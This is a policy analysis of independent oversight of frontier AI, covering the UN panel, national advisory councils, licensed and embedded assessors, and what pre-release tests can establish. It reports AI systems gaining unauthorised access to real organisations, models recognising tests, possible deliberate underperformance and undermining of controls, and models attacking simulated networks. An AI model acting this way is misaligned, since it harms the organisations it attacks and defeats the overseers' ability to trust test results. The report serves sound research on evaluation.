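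The panel is supposed to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but its report presents a "broad consensus", with a note that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which claims the 40 experts argued about, or why dangers from frontier models get so much space compared with the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members.

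They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but then relies heavily on developers' figures. The panel could hardly avoid this, since it has no models of its own to test and developers hold much of the evidence. But it could mark which findings depend on a company's unverified claims.

The panel's funding is another concern. The resolution required the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary donations, which donors must make public. The panel has named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors, but has not given amounts or conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that donors influenced a finding, and the September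 brief was not favourable to OpenAI. But the UN could settle much of the argument by publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. The climate panel keeps its members' declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

The UN's role is larger than some governments intended. Oweke writes that these governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates in this field. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat. The staff who help draft the reports answer to the panel on content, which is a sensible protection, but another UN institution employs them.

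### Ireland and France

National councils advise a single government, so their advice can be much more specific. Ireland set up its AI Advisory Council in January 2024 for an initial two years. According to the Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* (2025), the council answers requests from the government and also draws up its own plan of work on the issues it considers most important. Setting its own plan lets it examine problems that ministers would rather avoid and are unlikely to ask about.

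Before the council's launch, the minister responsible told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that members would speak for themselves and not for their employers. He wanted the council to provide expert advice, not to be a forum for interest groups.

The Irish council is supposed to promote trustworthy AI to the public through interviews and events. This task also fits badly with independent advice, because an expert who has spent a year reassuring people about AI may be slower to warn them about it. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, which provides the council's secretariat, also has to help businesses adopt AI.

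France's council is older. It was called the National Digital Council until September 2025, when the government restructured it as the AI and Digital Council by amending its 2017 governing decree. The council's *The AI and Digital Council* describes it as an independent body under the authority of the minister for AI and digital affairs. It has two co-chairs and 15 other members, including four members of parliament and eight outside experts. The prime minister's appointees serve unpaid for two years and can serve a second term.

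The French council is independent in its conclusions, since it may write its opinions freely. A majority of its members can also take up a subject without a request from ministers. The council is less independent in other respects. It draws up its yearly programme with the minister's priorities in view, and the Directorate General for Enterprises, a government department, houses its staff. It also helps develop France's positions in European and international negotiations, so if it later criticised one of them, it might be criticising its own work.

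The French government may consult the council on draft laws but does not have to. Neither council's description of its work mentions that ministers must respond to its advice. A minister can therefore leave an unwelcome opinion unanswered, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone considered it.

### What advice can achieve alone

Advice sometimes changes decisions, and the UN panel is an example. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, it is the direct product of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body, a temporary group of experts that worked in 2023 and 2024. States agreed to create the panel in September 2024 and founded it 11 months later. But this advice was easy to take, because governments had to give up very little and took on no obligations. Their acceptance of it is almost no evidence of whether a government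 would delay a profitable model because a panel was worried about it.

The UN panel is probably most useful to governments that have no experts of their own. Its *Preliminary Report* cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Even many rich countries lack the staff to assess a frontier model. Ministers without such staff have few other sources that don't come from companies with a commercial interest. They can use the panel's work to decide which systems to buy or which attacks to prepare for, but they still can't make a foreign developer change its model.

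Without access to unreleased models, the panel can only warn about dangers that others have already found and disclosed. It took up OpenAI's incident because OpenAI made it public, and it would have no means of discovering a similar incident that a company kept secret.

A comply-or-explain duty, like those some governments have towards their fiscal councils, would be awkward to add to the UN panel's mandate. The panel is not allowed to make recommendations, so governments would have nothing to comply with. It also has no equivalent of a fiscal rule, because no international rule yet sets how safe an AI model must be.

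The footnotes in the Oxford proposal offer a more modest way to get an answer. The UN could let any government attach a public dissent to a report within, say, a month of publication, without adopting the part of the proposal that lets states rewrite the text. This would not delay or weaken the report. Most governments would probably stay silent, but one that later rejected the panel's evidence would have to explain why it had not objected at the time.

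## Private auditors, embedded assessors and company-funded boards

Developers have given a few private organisations access to unreleased AI models, but the UN's panel has no such access. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought outside researchers into their offices. Some American states have passed laws to license private assessors or require developers to hire them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds an Oversight Board that can overrule some of its decisions about users' posts.

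Private auditors, embedded assessors and company-funded boards usually depend on the company they oversee for money, access or both. Financial auditors have been in a similar position for more than a century, so their record gives some idea of what to expect.

### Licensing private assessors

Kalkar and colleagues compare the American laws and bills on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private assessors that governments license or designate to check AI.

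| Law or bill | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs, but no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A pilot with up to five IVOs; companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
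| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence for IVOs, which choose the risks they assess |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by IVOs that the federal testing centre licenses |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Compulsory assessments twice a year by IVOs that the Commerce Department licenses |

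California and Illinois have each passed only part of what a working audit system needs. California will decide who is qualified to assess AI but doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor. Illinois requires audits, which must cover catastrophic risks, but names no authority to decide who may carry them out. Its law requires only that auditors be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. If a developer pays its own auditor, whether that auditor counts as financially independent will depend on how strictly Illinois reads the term. A strict reading might exclude any auditor that gets much of its income from one developer, while a loose one might exclude only an auditor that owns shares in the developer.

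Illinois could accept California's designation as proof of competence. The timing would be tight because California's designations are due by 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin.

The federal draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might attract more firms to a risky new business, but it would remove a reason for them to be careful. Financial auditors have that reason because investors can sue them for carelessly missing a fraud. An IVO with immunity would owe nothing to the people harmed by its carelessness.

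### One assessment, from plan to report

Kalkar and colleagues describe how an independent verification organisation (IVO) should work. If a school district were considering an AI maths tutor that a small company had built on a frontier model, a committee would choose an assessor licensed for education, since a licence to test hacking skills would not cover classrooms.

Before testing anything, the assessor would record a plan that names the version of the tutor, the question to answer, the methods and the evidence it needs. It would also explain any later change to the plan. This would make it harder to drop a test because the result was awkward.

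The tutor's maker probably can't supply all the evidence because it doesn't know how the frontier developer trained the underlying model, so the law would have to require the developer to share information too. The body that licenses assessors would check that each request was necessary and proportionate. To protect trade secrets, the assessor could read sensitive records in a controlled environment that restricts copying.

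The company could then correct any problems or dispute the findings. The assessor would retest the corrections, and a second assessor would examine technical disputes. Unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. The school district would learn how the tutor performs with pupils without learning the developer's secrets, and policymakers would receive anonymous data on failures that recur across many assessments.

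Finding enough qualified assessors may be the hardest part. There are currently no agreed criteria for certifying AI assessors and no institutions to do it. The paper proposes a professional certificate that assessors would have to renew, and proficiency tests like those for forensic scientists. Organisers could slip some test cases into assessors' ordinary work to see how careful they are when they think nobody is watching.

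The scheme needs a licensing body, a certifier, an arbitrator and an administrator for the money. It would take years to build, which weakens one of the main arguments for private assessment, that it is quicker to set up than a regulator.

### Who pays the assessor

An auditor paid by the developer it audits can lose money by reporting a flaw. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, of which $500,000 is profit, and the auditor finds a serious flaw. If it keeps quiet, it has a 90% chance of keeping the client for four more years, but if it reports the flaw, the chance falls to 40%. Those four years are worth $2 million in profit, so reporting the flaw would cost the auditor $1 million on average.

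Keeping quiet also carries a risk for the auditor. If there is a 5% chance that someone discovers the omission, and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million in damages and lost business, the expected cost of silence is $500,000. The auditor is still $500,000 better off than if it had disclosed the problem. Disclosure is the better financial choice only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

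Now suppose the law makes the developer pay the same $2 million into a common fund, and an independent administrator assigns auditors based on the quality of their past work. Because the developer's opinion no longer affects the auditor's next contract, the auditor loses no money by being honest, but it would still lose $500,000 on average by staying silent.

A common fund also stops developers from shopping around for a favorable report, which can get them a clean result even when every assessor is honest. If each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a real flaw and they make mistakes independently, a developer that privately hires three and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance of a clean result (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% with one assigned assessor.

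Kalkar and colleagues add several rules to their version of the fund. Assessors would compete for work first on the quality of their plans and then on price. A developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or a gap in its expertise, but could not choose a replacement. The administrator would pay assessors for completed stages of work, regardless of how favourable the results were or how many failures they found. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original assessor could block.

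The administrator would become the assessors' most important customer, so they would have a reason to please it instead of the developers. If the administrator was worried about upsetting the industry, the assessors might still be lenient. But an administrator has less to gain from a clean report than a developer waiting to release a product, and the proposal would require the administrator to publish independently audited accounts.

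### METR at Anthropic

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company under an agreement with it. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) on the grounds that an assessor who sees only the finished model cannot tell how the company used earlier versions or how well it monitored them. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face well before any final test.

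In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive such access. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

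Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require them to redact certain sensitive material, but it cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR soon put these terms into practice. On 5 November it published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

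METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

Redaction was a smaller problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Closer access may make redaction a bigger problem, because the most revealing evidence is often what a company least wants competitors to see.

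The public still gains something from an assessor who can read the unredacted version of a company's report. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

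Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. He also rejects the comparison with banks, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

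METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. METR (2026) publicly called the evidence in one Anthropic risk report inadequate, even though it agreed with the report's conclusion. But Gyges is right that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss its assessors, so METR's independence depends on Anthropic's willingness to put up with criticism.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

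Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

The published terms differ a good deal between agreements. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also includes further terms from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

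| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive material | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
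| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not employee-like. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

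The rules on conversations could limit what Apollo learns and what it can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that colleagues switched off a monitoring tool to speed up training. If the engineer is not on a pre-approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter in any depth, which could easily discourage the engineer from saying more. Even if the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

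Companies have a fair reason for some of these restrictions, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to see office rumours published. But an assessor could check a rumour against the company's records without telling managers who started it, so the approved list is harder to justify than the rule on publication.

The right to explain such limits is probably the most useful part of these agreements. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. In an earlier review, OpenAI asked METR (2025) to delete a reference to an unpublished draft. METR deleted it, told readers and left its conclusions unchanged.

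According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles OpenAI set out in September also include having time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because criminals could otherwise exploit a flaw before the company repaired it. This argument is much weaker for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody outside can exploit that. Developers also release models so often that, with a long delay, readers could learn about a model only after its successor is out.

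The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if that includes its worst result. It will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of how OpenAI governs itself, quotes a committee member as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Transluce's findings will therefore reach people who have real influence over releases but belong to OpenAI's own structure.

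Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent check. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the work resembles contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but an assessor that its client might buy has an obvious conflict of interest.

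Transluce and METR, in its work at Anthropic, take no payment, which removes the incentive in the example above to keep a paying client. But both still need the company's permission to return. Unpaid work also depends on donors, who may not be able to fund a thorough assessment of every large developer every year.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike either AI company, Meta has agreed in advance to obey an outside body on certain questions. Users of Facebook and Meta's other platforms can appeal to the Oversight Board against a decision to remove a post or leave it up. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them, much as a government may under a comply-or-explain duty.

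The board's funding protects it better than a yearly contract would. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust's company, not Meta, employs the board's members, and the trustees must consent before anyone ends a member's contract. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can stop adding more, and the board relies entirely on these further payments to continue.

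The board rules on posts, not on how Meta builds its products, and it cannot inspect an AI model or delay its release. It also cannot block or reverse changes to Meta's policies. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for announcing these changes hastily.

The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI, draws lessons from the board's own work. The board's members know more than most about running an oversight body, but they also have an interest in AI companies adopting their model, which would raise the board's standing and might give it work.

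A similar board for AI could rule on whether a new model met the developer's own safety framework. The trust would work well for such a board, but getting the developer to promise to obey its rulings would be much harder. Restoring a single post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a leading model could cost its developer a lot. The fact that Meta obeys rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would accept a ruling against a release.

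### A standards board with auditors

Assessors also need a standard to assess against. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI oversight lacks one. He points out that companies already have safety frameworks and internal reviews. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses of AI, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But no independent body checks that companies follow their own procedures. Gadinis wants a private board to write a common standard and a corps of auditors to verify that each laboratory meets it. The White House accord requires companies to engage auditors by the end of December, but those auditors have no such standard.

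Gadinis prefers a private board because, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency. He models it on the board that sets international accounting standards. The profession's own bodies set it up in London in 1973 as a committee, and for a quarter of a century it was, in Gadinis's words, "a club". It became independent in 2001, after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, made independence a condition of recognising its rules. Board members had to work full-time and give up their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation they did not control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

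This is a good design for keeping politicians away from technical decisions, but the history also shows that a private board depends heavily on government. The accountants reformed their committee under pressure from a regulator, and companies follow accounting standards because the law requires them to. AI developers face no such pressure to accept a private board's standard. If a federal agency applied that pressure, the president would gain some influence over the standard, as with a FINRA for AI, but less than if the agency wrote it.

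Time is another problem, since the accountants' committee took 28 years to become independent. An AI board could copy the committee's final design and move much faster, but it would have to write standards for a technology that experts don't yet know how to measure well.

### The test of financial auditing

Financial auditing supports part of the case for private assessment. Private firms audit thousands of companies every year, far more than most governments could examine with their own staff. They can often pay higher salaries than a public agency can, which matters even more in AI because the developers compete for the same experts. Private assessors can also start quickly. METR was working inside Anthropic in 2026, while Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028.

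Critics of private assessment argue that auditors have been too lenient with the clients who pay them. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron and earned even more from selling it other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work.

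Kalkar and colleagues want a similar restriction for AI, which would bar assessors from earning money by fixing the problems they find. Such a rule could affect Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator.

But Congress did not change who pays for audits. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues cite compulsory fees as a model, but those fees fund only the board that inspects the auditors. A common fund that assigned and paid AI assessors would go further than American financial auditing does, so the record of auditing can show why such a fund might be necessary but not whether it would work.

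Client-paid audits are tolerable in finance because auditors face inspections, lawsuits and the loss of their licence, and because a company needs an audit to sell its shares to the public. AI assessors face little of this pressure so far, and except under the Illinois law, a developer usually doesn't need an assessor.

AI oversight could easily copy a rule from finance. A listed American company that changes its auditor must tell investors and disclose whether it had disagreed with the former auditor about the accounts. Under a similar rule, AI developers could still look for a more lenient assessor, but they would have to disclose publicly that they had dismissed the last one.

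## What assessment before release can and cannot establish

Even an independent assessor with full access has to judge a model that the public has not used yet. Tests before release can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it cannot, or that it will behave well once people start using it.

### What early tests are for

The most obvious purpose of an early test is to stop a release or attach conditions to it. Developers mostly make these decisions themselves. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The EU's compulsory conformity assessments apply to certain finished systems but not to general-purpose models like Astra.

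Early tests can also give defenders time. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic gave security researchers limited access to Claude Mythos Preview when it unveiled the model on 7 April 2026. They could look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. The voluntary 30-day US federal window has the same aim. A month may be long enough to repair a flaw in one program, but a hospital would need much longer to replace its old computers.

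A developer that expects an outside review has to write down claims that someone can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. A reviewer can accept one claim and reject another, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe.

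Finally, early test results give later monitoring a baseline. OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that worked in earlier rounds of testing. If a model starts to misbehave after an update, investigators can compare it with the version assessors tested.

### A failed attempt proves little

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. If a model breaks into a test network once, it clearly has the ability. But a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or confusing instructions. A patient criminal might succeed with the same model.

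The choice of test matters as much as the effort. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges in attacking real software and hardware. But on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan a whole attack and recover from its mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. An assessor who used only the first test would have missed the improvement.

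Tests also become less useful over time. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, notes that the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The 100% score shows only that the old benchmark had become too easy.

### Eight months of cyber tests at AISI

AISI once relied mainly on capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these were too simple and did not properly represent the monitoring an attacker would face. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack.

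One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which a human professional needs about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

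| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the update caused the improvement on The Last Ones, since luck could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If the model did improve, a finding about the first version was out of date as soon as Anthropic released the update, even though the model's name stayed the same.

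AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the well-protected network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI planted no weakness for a model to find. The models had access to the network but no password. They had to take control of its research section by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

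AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50.

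*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A typical run lasted long enough for an alert security team to notice something. The network was also small, had no real users and lacked one of the standard Windows protections for passwords.

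AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the results do not show that the models could have got through the outer defences. But the error probably doesn't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since all three attacked the same range.

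The test may also have understated the danger in other ways. AISI pointed out that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the models' results. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The speed of change surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer. By February, according to gentic.news, AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7. In April the best model could complete an attack on a weakly defended network less than a third of the time. If a company had relied on that finding to judge its own defences, its assessment would have been badly out of date by December. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now considers cyber risk analyses from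 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, but did not publish the results until about two weeks after the model came out. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and AISI's results later supported that rating.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and an assessor runs n independent tests that represent real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

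(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day in a million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | 56 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The rate could also be zero, and the assessor cannot tell which from the tests. OpenAI used more than 54,000 simulated tasks to examine GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Even if that many tasks had produced no failures, there could still be dozens a day at the same level of use.

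The same arithmetic explains why successes are more informative than failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 imply that it would beat Zero Energy at least 78% of the time. If it had failed all 12 runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, which is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

A thousand failures in a million answers a day would be a nuisance if they were wrong sums, but a catastrophe if they were usable instructions for making a weapon. For the worst harms, an assessor needs to rule out failure rates far lower than any practical number of tests can rule out.

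Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how rare serious failures can be. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic first found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Counting each incident as one transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, an assessor running 3,000 similar tests would have only a 6% chance of seeing one.

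The 3/n rule is also optimistic, because real tests are rarely independent or fully representative. If an assessor repeats each of 30 prompts 100 times, the result is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Users will also ask for things the assessor never thought of.

Attackers are even harder to account for, because they look for failures on purpose. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A random sample of ordinary requests would probably miss it, but an attacker could use software to try thousands of wordings, then reuse and share the one that works.

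### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the calculation is almost useless, because the tests no longer represent ordinary use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research showing that recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and argues that giving assessors a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem.

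Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. In 3,000 tests, it will mistake only about 30 for real use. The chance that it behaves well in all 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If it does, the assessor would probably report a failure rate below 0.1%, even though the rate in real use is 1%. Making the tests more realistic would help much more than running more of them.

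A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. This would be hard to distinguish from poor elicitation, since the assessor sees a failed attempt either way. In the limitations of its risk report, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

Good results can mislead even without any deception by the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well on safety benchmarks. She argues that researchers still have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

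The Anthropic incidents show that bad results can be ambiguous too. Claude attacked real companies after being told that everything was simulated, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the targets were real. But a safer model might have noticed the evidence that they were. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from that position.

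### Use inside the company

A company may have been using a model internally for months before it is tested for public release. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. An internal model can write code, run experiments and get access to company systems, so it could cause harm even if it is never released to customers.

METR studied this danger in its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, but companies have few firm obligations in this area. The critic Mowshowitz quotes objects that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks contains no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need some freedom to experiment, since they cannot study a model without running it. But that is a better reason to use the model in a secure test environment than to give it wide access to company systems.

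Earlier testing also carries dangers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its AI agents acted against real people, and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October. AISI therefore could not have run those highest-risk tests for a developer planning to release a model in September.

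### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its October 2026 review, METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's August report but not with the company's reasons. The report had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, up from very low in the previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's judgement on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence.

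They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This doubt is serious because a test that would give a reassuring result either way provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous before testing. With a good method, 95% of safe models pass and only 5% of dangerous ones do. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. If the method instead misses 60% of dangerous models but is otherwise the same, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6.6%.

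METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If the risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, it stays low only until a more capable model arrives. METR's review appeared three months after the date the report covered, so its conclusion was already becoming outdated. Safeguards and good behaviour could in principle keep the risk low as models improve, but METR found these parts of Anthropic's case less convincing.

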